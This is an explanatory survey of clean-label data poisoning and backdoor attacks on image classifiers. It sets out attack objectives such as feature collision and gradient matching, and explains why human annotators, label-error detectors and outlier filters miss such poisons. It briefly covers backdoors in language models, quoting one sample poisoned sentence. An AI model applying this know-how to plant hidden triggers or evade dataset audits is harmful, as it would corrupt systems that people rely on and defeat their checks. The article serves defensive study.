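# Why clean-label poisons evade label inspection and dataset auditing

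## What a clean-label poison is

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. In the simplest kind, the label is wrong, as when a photograph of a truck is labeled "bird". A clean-label poison is a training example whose label looks correct to a human observer but whose content the attacker has altered so that a model trained on it misbehaves. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gave these attacks their usual name and pointed out that the attacker doesn't need access to the people who assign the labels. The attacker can simply leave the altered images on the web, and the poison enters the dataset if a scraper collects them and an honest labeler labels them correctly.

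Most of the research is on image classifiers, and much of it uses the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, including frogs, airplanes, birds and dogs.

### Wrong labels and right ones

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the standard dirty-label version, the attacker takes images of various things, stamps a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of each, and relabels them all "bird". A model trained on enough of them learns to associate the pattern with the label "bird". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) shows a row of such images, and most people who glanced at a picture and its label together would see that the label is wrong. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) lists two giveaways in these images, the incorrect class and the visible trigger.

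In the clean-label version, the attacker starts with real images of birds and leaves the label "bird" unchanged. This makes the attack harder. When Turner and colleagues stamped the ordinary trigger on correctly labeled images, the attack mostly failed: even at 25% poisoning, it passed a 50% success rate for only one class. The model can already classify these images from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on a pattern in the corner. Clean-label backdoors therefore need more than a stamped trigger, and the attacks differ mainly in what else they do.

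### One chosen input, or any input with a trigger

Targeted poisoning, also called triggerless poisoning, makes a model misclassify one chosen test input that nobody has altered. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe and can modify only a small part of the training set. A human checks every training image, including the modified ones, and labels it correctly. The system then does well on its validation data and goes into service, where it seems to work normally until it classifies that bag as safe.

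*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical backdoor in a face-recognition system that might give full authority to anyone wearing sunglasses, which serve as the trigger. A backdoor can affect any number of inputs, but the attacker has to add the trigger to each one. Targeted poisoning affects only the input chosen in advance and requires no tampering at test time, so it suits cases where tampering is impossible, such as a face camera at a staffed security desk.

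The term *target class* has different meanings in the two literatures. In targeted poisoning, it is the true class of the attacked input, and the class the poisons belong to is called the *base class*. In backdoor work, it is the class the trigger should make the model predict, which in a clean-label backdoor is also the class the poisons come from.

### The frog and the airplane

The attack in *Poison Frogs*, called feature collision, is a good running example because its objective fits on one line. A neural network processes an image layer by layer, turning it into a list of numbers, or vector, at each layer. The vector at the second-to-last layer summarizes the image, and the space of such vectors is called the feature space. The last layer only has to divide that space into classes with flat boundaries.

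Take a photograph of a frog, *b* (the base), and a photograph of an airplane, *t* (the target), which the attacker would like the model to call a frog. Write *f*(*x*) for the feature vector of an image *x*. The poison *p* is the image that solves

*p* = argminₓ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β ‖*x* − *b*‖²

The first term is small when the altered frog's feature vector is close to the airplane's. The second is small when the altered picture is still nearly the same, pixel by pixel, as the original frog. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Both can be small at once because the function *f* is so complicated that a slight, well-chosen change in pixels can move the feature vector a long way.

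A labeler looks at *p*, sees a frog, and labels it "frog", but its feature vector lies among those of the airplanes. Suppose the victim uses transfer learning, taking features from a pretrained network and training only the last layer. The features are then fixed, so training can fit the label only by moving the decision boundary. When the boundary moves to put *p* on the frog side, the airplane *t*, whose feature vector is right beside that of *p*, ends up on the frog side too. Training doesn't correct this error because *t* is not in the training set.

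Shafahi and colleagues tested this case on a dog-versus-fish task, running the attack 1,099 times with a different target image and a single added poison each time. Every attack succeeded. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, while overall test accuracy, initially 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2%. They attribute the perfect success rate partly to the setup. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and there were only 1,801 training examples, so the model was certain to fit every example, including the poison.

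The attack was harder on CIFAR-10, where *Poison Frogs* retrained all the layers. A single poisoned frog did not make the network misclassify the target airplane, because retraining changed the early layers and moved the poison's feature vector back among the frogs. The attack worked with about 50 poisons built from different frogs, each with a faint overlay of the airplane at 30% opacity. It succeeded against 53% of randomly chosen airplanes, and against 70% when the targets were airplanes that the model already classified with low confidence. *Poison Frogs* judges that an unsuspecting labeler would still almost certainly call the 30% images frogs, though the overlay becomes noticeable at 50%.

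### Other clean-label attacks

A second weakness of feature collision is that the attacker must know the victim's feature extractor. A frog that collides with the airplane in one network's feature space may be far from it in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) loosens this requirement with the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it. If a linear classifier gives all the poisons one label, it must give that label to every point in the region they enclose. The looser condition also leaves fewer visible traces. In an experiment that poisoned images of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, feature collision left fish shapes in the hooks, while the convex polytope attack left almost none.

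In that attack, the target usually ends up just inside the edge of the region, where a small difference between networks can put it outside. The attack in *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) keeps the target near the center of the poisons. It raised the success rate by 26.75% on average in transfer learning with all layers retrained, and took about a twelfth of the time to compute.

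Gradient matching, the attack in *Witches' Brew*, uses training gradients rather than relying on feature space. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples. This direction is called the gradient. The poisons are correctly labeled images whose combined gradient points the same way as the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target, so training on them also teaches the model to mislabel the target. The attack works on networks trained from scratch, where the older attacks mostly fail. On an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues reached 90% success, against 1.25% for the feature-collision objective in the same framework.

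The remaining attacks are backdoors. Turner and colleagues showed that a crude filter followed by human inspection finds some ordinary backdoor images. They also designed the label-consistent attack. Simply adding a trigger to correctly labeled images fails because the model can classify them without it. The label-consistent attack therefore first alters images of the target class slightly to make them harder for a model to recognize, and then adds the trigger. The model is then more likely to rely on the trigger because it is easier to learn.

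A hidden-trigger backdoor keeps the trigger out of the training set, so the trigger first appears when the attacker uses it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes poisons that look like the target class but lie close, in feature space, to images of another class with the trigger pasted on. The method is feature collision with a stamped image in place of the airplane. Saha and colleagues tested the attack on fine-tuned models, and *Sleeper Agent* extended the idea to networks trained from scratch.

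*Narcissus* (2022) reduces how much the attacker needs to know about the training data. The attacker needs only representative examples of the target class to compute the trigger, a pattern designed to push any input strongly toward that class. The reported poisoning rate is 0.05% or less, which would be at most 25 images in a training set the size of CIFAR-10's.

*Wicked Oddities* keeps the trigger unchanged and focuses on which images to put it on. The attacker picks the target-class images that look least like the rest of their class, because a model that cannot classify an image by the usual features will rely on the trigger. Using a simple patch as the trigger on 5% of one CIFAR-10 class, Nguyen and colleagues achieved a 31% success rate with randomly chosen images and 90% with selected ones. When they poisoned 20% of the class, even randomly chosen images gave a 78% success rate, so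 the failure that Turner and colleagues saw with a plain trigger does not occur in every training setup.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender sees

In all of these attacks, the attacker controls a small share of the training examples and nothing else about the training run. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on defenses, describes the common threat model, in which the attacker replaces a few examples with altered versions and leaves their labels unchanged. The attacker either overwrites a small patch of the image or changes every pixel by at most a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Common values of ε are 8 and 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The altered images may enter the dataset through a data supplier or the web, where, as *SAGE* recounts, an attacker could buy expired domains that the dataset points to.

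Attacks differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, and published success rates are hard to compare without accounting for this. Shafahi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the victim's model but has a training set similar to the victim's. Geiping and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture but not the random starting weights. Nguyen and colleagues assume the least knowledge, since their attacker supplies the images for one class and sees no images from the other classes.

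The defender has the finished dataset but, in the threat model of *SAGE*, does not know how many poisons it contains, which examples they are, which input is under attack, which class the attacker wants, the perturbation budget or the type of attack. Overall accuracy does not reveal the attack either, because targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one input, and a backdoor does not activate on test images that lack the trigger.

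### Measuring a check and an attack

Suppose an attacker has put 500 poisons into CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 1%, and a check flags 900 images, 450 of which are poisons. Its *recall*, the share of poisons it flags, is 450 out of 500, or 90%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of clean images it wrongly flags, is 450 out of 49,500, or about 0.9%. Half of the flagged images are still clean, because clean images far outnumber poisons. Han and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of removed images that are clean. Their figures of 35% to 51% for their own method on CIFAR-10 therefore look high beside other papers' numbers, although the method discarded less than 2% of the training set.

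The *attack success rate* measures the attack's effect on the model, not the performance of the check. For targeted poisoning, it is the share of attempts that succeed. If 20 attacks, each with its own target image, produce 15 misclassifications into the attacker's chosen class, the rate is 75%. For a backdoor, it is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside any one class, so if the model assigns 8,100 of them to the target class, the rate is 90%. High recall does not guarantee a low success rate. The imaginary check missed 50 poisons, as many as Shafahi and colleagues used in an entire attack on an airplane image.

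An auditor can ask four questions about each training example. Is its label right? Is it unusual for its class? Does its label agree with those of its nearest neighbors in feature space? Does it change training in a way that clean examples do not? The poisoned frog's label is right. The answers to the second and third questions depend on which network's feature space the auditor uses. A network trained on clean images places the frog among the airplanes, but the network that Shafahi and colleagues retrained with the frog in its training set had moved it back among the frogs.

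## What human reviewers catch and miss

People are fairly good at telling whether an image has the right label, and clean-label backdoors began as an attempt to get past human reviewers. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of their label-consistent paper, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry first measured how easily a person could find the poisoned images in the standard dirty-label attack.

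Researchers put 100 poisons into the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images, a set small enough for a dataset's owner to check by hand or get from a trusted source. They ran this classifier on all 50,000 images and recorded the probability it gave to each image's label. A truck labeled "bird" with a pattern in the corner gets a probability near zero, because the classifier has learned to recognize trucks but not to associate the pattern with birds. Among the 300 images with the lowest probabilities, more than 20 were poisons, and their labels were plainly wrong.

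A random 300 images would contain 0.6 poisons on average, so the filter found over thirty times as many as chance would. Still, it missed nearly 80 poisons, and most of the 300 images it selected were clean, probably because a classifier trained on so few images makes many mistakes. But the defender doesn't need to find every poison. Turner and colleagues expected that a handful of obviously mislabeled images would be enough to make someone look harder at the rest.

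### Why the standard attack needs wrong labels

Stamping the trigger only on correctly labeled bird images would get past such a check, but that attack mostly fails. Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 poisons for a successful backdoor when the labels were wrong, while attacks with fewer than 300 correctly labeled poisons had little effect.

The difference arises because each training step changes the model's weights most in response to examples the model gets wrong. A truck labeled "bird" keeps producing a large error until the model learns the pattern, which is the only thing these odd images share. A stamped bird produces very little error from the start, so it hardly changes the weights.

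The label-consistent attack raises that error by making the bird harder to recognize. With that change, 75 correctly labeled poisons gave a success rate above 50% on half of the classes. Turner and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by poisoning 300 automobile images and tracking the model's error on them throughout training. With the trigger, the error was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger, the error on the same images stayed high to the end, so the model was recognizing these automobiles mainly by the trigger.

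The new poisons are designed to get past the human reviewer, not the filter. They are hard to classify, so they may well end up among the 300 images the filter ranks lowest, which the reviewer then inspects. But ordinary datasets contain plenty of poor images, and a slightly odd bird labeled "bird" looks like one more of them. A better filter would send the reviewer more of these poisons, but the reviewer would still need a reason to remove them.

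### The Meta-Sift study

Turner and colleagues judged for themselves whether their altered images still matched their labels. In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) had professional annotators do this, to test whether people could pick out by hand the small clean set that many defenses need to start from.

The study used 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 images poisoned by a different attack. One attack changed only the labels, at random. Ten were dirty-label backdoors, which changed both the label and the image, using triggers that ranged from patches and watermarks to reflections and slight warping. The other five changed only the image: the label-consistent attack, the hidden-trigger attack and three versions of the *Narcissus* trigger.

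Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 annotators from three data-labeling companies and gave each set of images to three of them. Each annotator saw only one set, so nobody could apply what they had learned from one set to another. Annotators viewed each image with its label on a web page and decided whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

Annotators caught 91.67% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only the label, and 89.2% when the attacker had changed both label and image. They caught less than 14% when the attacker had changed only the image. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

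| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisons missed | Poisoned share of the images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% | about 1.0% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% | about 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures and assumes that annotators wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images in every set. Each set was 10% poisoned before the review. Removing every flagged image would therefore eliminate most of the mislabeled poisons but hardly change the share of image-only ones.

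On image-only attacks, the annotators caught at most 14 of every 100 poisons and flagged about 9 of every 100 clean images. This is only slightly better than flagging one image in ten at random, which would catch about 10 of every 100 poisons. A few of the altered images may have looked strange to the annotators, but the signal was too weak to be useful. In a set of 1,000 images containing 100 poisons, they would have flagged about 82 clean images to find at most 14 poisons.

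### The question the annotators answered

The instruction had two parts, and the results suggest that annotators mostly answered the second one, about the label. The ten attacks that changed both label and image used very different triggers, some of them plainly visible. If annotators had also been looking for triggers, they should have caught more of these poisons than of the ones with only a wrong label, but they caught slightly fewer. With only three annotators on the label-only set, the gap between 8.33% and 10.8% could be chance, but there is no sign that the triggers helped annotators spot the poisons.

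A clean-label poison has a correct label, such as "bird" on an image of a bird. An annotator who rejects the label has made a mistake, so more care, more time or a second opinion will tend to confirm the label. Agreement between several annotators, a common way to improve label quality, doesn't catch the poison for the same reason.

It would be useful to know whether the image has been altered, but the annotator has very little evidence to judge by. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels on a side, and many are blurry. The annotator also has no original for comparison, and must decide from a single picture whether its texture comes from a low-quality camera or an attacker.

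### How far the figures carry

The study's task was easier than a real audit in some ways. One image in ten was a poison, whereas the *Narcissus* attack reportedly needs at most one in 2,000. Each annotator also saw only one kind of attack, so in most of the image-only sets all 100 poisons had the same trigger, which gave an attentive person many chances to notice it. The lack of originals was realistic, because auditors of scraped data don't usually have them either.

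The error rates also come from small groups of reviewers. Fifteen people reviewed the image-only attacks, three for each, so one careless or unusually sharp annotator could greatly change the result for an attack. The label-only figure comes from three people and 300 judgments of poisoned images. An auditor who plans a sample around these error rates should treat them as rough.

The five image-only attacks were also all backdoors. Zeng and colleagues did not test human reviewers on feature collision or any other targeted attack, so the claim that a labeler would accept the frogs in *Poison Frogs* still rests on the judgment of the researchers who made them. Zeng and colleagues also used only CIFAR-10, and they name image resolution and subject matter as open questions. Resolution is the more worrying one, because a change that is invisible in a 32-by-32-pixel image might be easy to see in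 a full-size photograph.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a more recent test with larger images and a different kind of attack. The attack targets training sets enlarged with artificial images from a diffusion model. The attacker makes a small change to the model's internal representation partway through generating an image, rather than adding noise to the pixels. The finished image then carries the trigger.

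Twenty participants tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five, after the researchers had told them what backdoor triggers usually look like. The groups came from a subset of CIFAR-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet and a set of car photographs, with 200 groups for each dataset. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. The participants were wrong 80.78% of the time on CIFAR-10, 80.43% on ImageNet and 79.45% on the cars.

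This design removes the ambiguity in the Meta-Sift question, because labels played no part in the task and participants knew that every group contained a poison. They still did no better than chance, and higher resolution made no apparent difference. The attack did work, with a success rate of 98% on the CIFAR-10 subset, 72% on ImageNet and 40% on the cars, which have 196 classes.

The main reservation is that the attack's designers ran the test themselves and tested no other attack. Changing an image while a model is still generating it can produce differences that look like natural variation in the scene, whereas noise added to the pixels of a finished photograph may be easier to spot. The result therefore doesn't show how the five attacks in the Meta-Sift study would look at full size.

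In text, reviewers can also notice meaning. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), a paper on backdoors in language models, includes a trial in which six machine-learning doctoral students received 100 unlabeled sentences from a standard sentiment dataset. One was a poison that had already passed a series of automated defenses: "The micromanagement from Alberta creates endless conflict." The students had read the paper and had unlimited time, but did not know whether the set contained any poisons. Two of the six identified the poison.

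Two of the six people found the one poison among 100 sentences, which is far better than guessing, but the other four missed it even though they knew the attack well. *SteganoBackdoor* draws no conclusion from the trial because it was so small and because one in 100 is a far higher proportion of poisons than a real dataset would contain.

### Visible artifacts and the perturbation budget

Reviewers catch more poisons when the attacker changes the images a lot. Larger changes generally make the attack stronger, but at some point they make the image look wrong. In *Poison Frogs*, the overlaid airplane became noticeable at 50% opacity. When Turner and colleagues varied how far they could alter an image to make it hard to classify, larger changes gave higher success rates but made the label less plausible. Their method tends to add features of another class, so with large enough changes, a bird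 starts to look like something else. An ordinary label check can then catch the poison, because its label no longer fits the image.

The researchers limited the change to each image to 300 in most of their tests, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all its pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so the typical change to each is about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. At 1,200, the highest limit they illustrate, it is about 22. Every image they inspected at the limit of 300 still matched its label, though this was again their own judgment.

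Reviewers can't rely on attackers to make visible changes, because an attack often loses little effectiveness when its changes are kept too small to see. *Megatron* (2024), which describes a clean-label backdoor for vision transformers (a type of image classifier), compares the attack with and without a step that masks most of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, masking cut the average squared difference between the original and poisoned images to about a twentieth, while the success rate fell only from 98.97% to 96.03%. The success rate also fell by about three percentage points on the three other datasets. People don't always notice the pixel differences measured here, but the results show how far an attacker can reduce the changes to an image and still have a working attack.

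The attacker can also make up for a fainter trigger with more poisons. Turner and colleagues replaced the black-and-white corner pattern with one that only brightened or darkened the existing pixels by 16 levels. In their test on dogs, 75 poisons were no longer enough, but 300 (0.6% of the training set) were.

An attacker can poison the training data with a faint trigger and use a bolder one later. Turner and colleagues trained models on poisons with the faint pattern, so someone reviewing the training data would have seen only that version. They then tested the models with the original black-and-white pattern, which worked almost every time wherever the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time.

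## Why label-error detectors pass correctly labeled poisons

Large training sets contain too many images to check by hand, so dataset owners use software to find the labels most likely to be wrong. These label-error detectors, designed to catch accidental mistakes, compare each label with a model's prediction for the image and flag strong disagreements as possible errors.

### Confident learning

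*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding label errors, which is available as free software called cleanlab. The method first gets predictions for each image from a model that was not trained on that image, because a network can memorize the wrong labels in its training data and then predict them. To get these predictions, the auditor splits the dataset into four parts, trains a model on three of them, records its predictions for the fourth, and repeats this until every image has a prediction.

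Each class then gets a threshold. The threshold for "airplane" is the average probability of "airplane" over all the images that carry that label:

*t*ⱼ = average of *p*(*j*; *x*) over all images *x* labeled *j*

An image counts as a probable airplane if its predicted probability of "airplane" meets or exceeds the threshold for that class. If it passes the thresholds for several classes, it is assigned to the most probable of them. Separate thresholds correct for a model that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

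The method enters these counts in a table called the confident joint, with a row for each given label and a column for each probable true class. Images on the diagonal have labels that match their probable true class, and the rest are suspected label errors. An image that passes no threshold doesn't enter the table. On ImageNet, the largest off-diagonal entry was 645 images labeled "projectile" whose probable true class was "missile".

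Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on the true class. For example, a leopard is more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". Under this assumption and some limits on the model's errors, they prove that their method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels switched, it found 86% to 88% of the switched labels, and 67% to 70% of the images it flagged were mislabeled.

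The proof also shows why the method is unsuited to detecting clean-label poisons. A poisoned frog labeled "frog" belongs on the diagonal, where the given label matches the true one, so the method would pass every such poison even if it made no errors.

### Small losses and margins

Other detectors monitor the model during training. A network usually learns clean, easy examples first and memorizes wrong labels later, so early in training a mislabeled example tends to have a high loss, the measure of the model's error on it. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses this by training two networks side by side. In each small batch of images, each network selects the examples with the smallest losses for the other to train on. The share they discard starts near zero and rises over the first ten passes through the data to the estimated share of wrong labels.

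Han, Yao and colleagues switched 45% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their method reached 87.6% test accuracy, against 56.5% for ordinary training. They note that the method works only if the classifier is reliable enough for a small loss to indicate a correct label.

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average each example's margin over many training passes instead. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The margin is the logit of the example's given label minus the largest other logit, and its average over training is called the area under the margin. If a bird is labeled "dog", the correctly labeled birds keep pushing the network toward "bird", and the mislabeled bird's margin stays negative for most of training. A correctly labeled dog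 of an unusual breed takes longer to learn, but its margin usually ends up positive.

Pleiss and colleagues set a cutoff by adding an extra class and moving a random portion of the images into it, one in eleven for a ten-class dataset, so that all of the moved images are deliberately mislabeled. The method then flags any other image whose average margin is at or below the 99th percentile for the extra class. Training stops partway, before the network has memorized the difficult examples. A second run moves a different random portion and checks the images that were moved in the first run.

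Pleiss and colleagues assume that correctly labeled examples, whether easy or hard, help a model generalize and that mislabeled ones hurt it. A clean-label poison violates that assumption because it is correctly labeled but still harms the model.

### A mislabeled airplane and two poisoned frogs

In this example, three images are labeled "frog", and the thresholds are 0.85 for frogs and 0.80 for airplanes. The first is an ordinary photograph of an airplane, mislabeled. The other two are altered photographs of frogs, and the scoring model still recognizes one of them as a frog. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity all three methods use the same probabilities.

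| Image labeled "frog" | Probability of frog | Probability of airplane | Confident learning | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled airplane | 0.02 | 0.92 | Flags it | 3.9 | −3.8 |
| Poison the model sees as a frog | 0.90 | 0.05 | Passes it | 0.1 | +2.9 |
| Poison the model sees as an airplane | 0.07 | 0.88 | Flags it | 2.7 | −2.5 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of "frog". The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the "frog" probability to the "airplane" probability, which equals the "frog" logit minus the "airplane" logit. Under all three methods, the mislabeled airplane stands out, the first poison looks like an easy frog, and the second looks almost as suspicious as the airplane.

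### When the model agrees with the label

The first poison passes the detector because the scoring model's prediction matches its label. One possible reason is that the attacker computed the alteration for a different network. For a separately trained scoring model, the alteration may amount to slight noise, and the model still classifies the image as a frog.

Another reason is that the scoring model may have learned from the other poisons. With four splits, each model trains on about three quarters of them. In a backdoor attack the poisons share a trigger, so the model can learn to give a high probability of "bird" to stamped birds it has not seen. The low error that Turner and colleagues measured on stamped automobiles is consistent with this. Splitting the data keeps a model from scoring an odd image it has memorized, but doesn't stop it from learning a pattern that appears in every split.

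Dirty-label backdoors can also pass a label-error detector if its scoring model was trained on the poisoned data. For example, if trucks stamped with a trigger are labeled "bird," a model trained on enough of them may score that label as correct. A scoring model trained on trusted images would expose the wrong label. But given a clean-label poison, such as an altered frog image labeled "frog," that model either classifies the image correctly as a frog, which matches the label, or misclassifies it because of the alteration.

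### When the reviewer restores the image

A label-error detector does flag a poison that its model misclassifies. Such a misclassification is likely in the transfer-learning attack of Shafahi and colleagues, because a last layer trained without the single poison would assign it to the target's class.

What happens to a flagged image depends on whether a person or software acts on the flag. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends confident learning for dirty-label poisons, to decide which examples people should review or software should remove. A person who reviews the poisoned frog image sees a frog labeled "frog", concludes that the software made a mistake, and puts the image back.

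Reviewers have good reason to expect false alarms. When Northcutt and colleagues checked a random 500 of the ImageNet images their method had flagged, 58% had a real problem, such as a wrong label, two objects in one picture or overlapping classes. The other 210 or so were false alarms. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that, on CIFAR-10, the errors that confident learning finds don't closely match those that people recognize. To a reviewer, a flagged poison with a correct label would look like another false alarm. It is unclear how often reviewers restore flagged poisons to the dataset, but the annotators in the Meta-Sift study rarely noticed poisons that altered only the image.

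Deleting every flagged image without review avoids this second failure. It doesn't necessarily hurt accuracy, which rose slightly when Northcutt and colleagues removed about 10% of ImageNet this way. Automatic relabeling could work too, at least when the features are fixed. Changing the poisoned frog's label to "airplane" would make the label wrong, but the image would no longer pull the decision boundary past the target. Acting on the software's flags without review could therefore stop a poison that a careful human reviewer would let back in, but it wouldn't stop the poison that the model classifies as a frog.

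### Measurements on clean-label poisons

We found no direct test of confident learning, small-loss selection or area under the margin on clean-label poisons. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in vision-language models, states that checks for inconsistent labels are less effective against such poisons but reports no measurements.

The closest evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who tested whether automatic scores could pick out a clean subset of CIFAR-10. One score was the loss during the first five passes through the data. Another was self-influence, an estimate of how much training on an image changes the model's loss on that image, which auditors also use to find mislabeled data. Researchers had noticed that many backdoor images have unusually low early losses, so Zeng and colleagues kept the 100 images in each class with the highest loss or self-influence and counted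 how many were clean.

These are the images that a label-error detector would treat as most suspicious. Turning the results around gives the share of poisons among them:

| Attack | Poisons in the whole class | Among the 100 highest losses | Among the 100 highest self-influence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted label flipping | 16.7% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| *Narcissus* | 10% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| *Poison Frogs* | 10% | 7.6% | 8.3% |

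Flipped labels are almost twice as common among the 100 most suspicious images as in the whole class, which is expected with label-error methods. The *Poison Frogs* images are slightly less common there than in the whole class, so a filter that discarded those 100 images would remove slightly fewer poisons than random deletion would.

*Narcissus* poisons are overrepresented among the highest early losses by about as much as flipped labels are, so the model doesn't always predict a clean-label poison's label at the start of training. A loss filter can therefore catch some of these poisons, but not many. If the class had its usual 5,000 images, about 500 were poisons, and discarding the 100 images with the highest losses would remove 18 of them. The test doesn't cover the rest of the ranking, and self-influence barely separates the same poisons from clean images.

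### Wrong labels on untouched images

Some backdoors work the opposite way, changing labels and leaving every image alone, so label-error detection ought to catch them. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) study one called FLIP, which optimizes which labels to change. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 wrong labels, or 3% of the training set, classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer.

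Dey and Islam kept the poisons and the test fixed and changed only the feature space. The test takes an image's 20 nearest neighbors and counts how many carry a different label, the same criterion that the Deep k-NN defense uses. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poison gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean image, where 0.5 is chance. The results for an attack that makes the model classify triggered dogs as cats were:

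| Features used for the neighbor test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same network trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since a defender who had the clean labels would have nothing to audit. It shows that this kind of network can learn adequate features for the task. The defender's features fail because training fitted them to the wrong labels, which moved the mislabeled dogs toward the cats.

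The trained network's loss detected the poisons better than its features did. For the dog-to-cat attack, the loss had an AUROC of 0.757, but catching 90% of the poisons meant deleting 29,393 clean images. The margin at the end of training did about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.766. Neither figure fairly tests co-teaching or area under the margin, which act before the network has memorized the wrong labels.

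### Better scores and worse models

Dey and Islam also ran confident learning on the DINOv2 features and compared it with their own prototype audit. The prototype audit drops the most distant fifth of each class's feature vectors, averages the others, and checks whether an image is closer to another class's average than to its own class's. They used each method to delete the same number of images, then retrained the network on the rest.

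Confident learning had a higher AUROC than the prototype audit on two of the four attacked class pairs, including dog-to-cat (0.959 against 0.951). But the model retrained after confident learning still classified 67.3% of triggered dogs as cats, compared with 25.7% after the prototype audit. A model trained on clean labels makes that mistake 6.1% of the time.

AUROC depends on the entire ranking of 50,000 images, while the audit deleted only the top 2,728. A method can rank most clean images well and still put too many of them at the top. The prototype audit scored higher, 0.727 to 0.353, on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the list.

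Even that measure isn't reliable. A finer-grained version of the neighbor test beat the original on both measures for dog-to-cat and truck-to-deer, but the retrained model was slightly more vulnerable both times. The prototype audit also depends on the attacker not knowing about it. When an attacker used its scores to choose which labels to change, it found 1.4% of the dog-to-cat poisons, while the cruder neighbor test found 58.5% of them. In a related test, one audit caught 45% of the poisons and another caught 28.4%, but attack success rates on the retrained models differed by only about two percentage points.

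These results come from one dataset, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2's features also separate the classes in CIFAR-10 well, and a nearest-neighbor classifier on them gets 96.3% of the images right. The features might not group medical scans or satellite photographs by class as cleanly.

### From label-only to clean-label poisons

A poisoned model's features can also mislead an audit for clean-label poisons. In feature space, training moved the mislabeled dogs toward the cats, and in *Poison Frogs* it moved the altered frog back among the frogs. In both cases, the trained network's features matched the label that an auditor would use the network to check. Retraining the model is also the right way to judge an audit for either kind of poison, because a few dozen missed images can be enough for an attack.

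The improvement from switching to DINOv2 probably doesn't carry over to correctly labeled poisons, because it depends on the label being wrong. A dog labeled "cat" lies among other dogs in the features of an independent encoder, so its label differs from those of its neighbors. A poisoned frog most likely lies among other frogs and shares their label, unless the alteration also fools that encoder. Better features may therefore make a label check more likely to pass the poison. Dey and Islam tested only wrong labels, so this remains a prediction.

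They found that only 265 of the 5,000 dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set could be relabeled "cat" and still share a label with at least half of their neighbors, which makes the change hard to detect. No truck met this condition for the label "deer", and on that pair the prototype audit removed the backdoor completely. On the other three pairs, about a quarter of triggered images were still classified as the attacker's class. An attacker who leaves the labels correct can start from almost any frog image, but one who changes only labels has to find images that meet this condition, and some pairs of classes have none.

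## Why outlier filters miss poisons

Before training, an outlier filter deletes images that are unusual for their class, without checking whether their labels are right. This seems better suited to catching clean-label poisons than label inspection is, because an altered frog might stand out among other frogs even though "frog" is the correct label.

### How the filters score an image

The simplest filter measures how far an image lies from the average of its class, called the centroid. For a class with *n* images, the centroid is

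*c* = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ), summed over all images in the class

and the score of an image *x* is its distance from that average, ‖*f*(*x*) − *c*‖. The filter deletes a fixed share of each class, starting with the highest scores. Here *f*(*x*) can be the raw pixels or the feature vector from a trained network. Pixel distances mostly reflect background, lighting and pose, while distances in feature space reflect whatever the network has learned to tell classes apart. A variant called the slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins two centroids, since movement in that direction brings an image closer to the other class.

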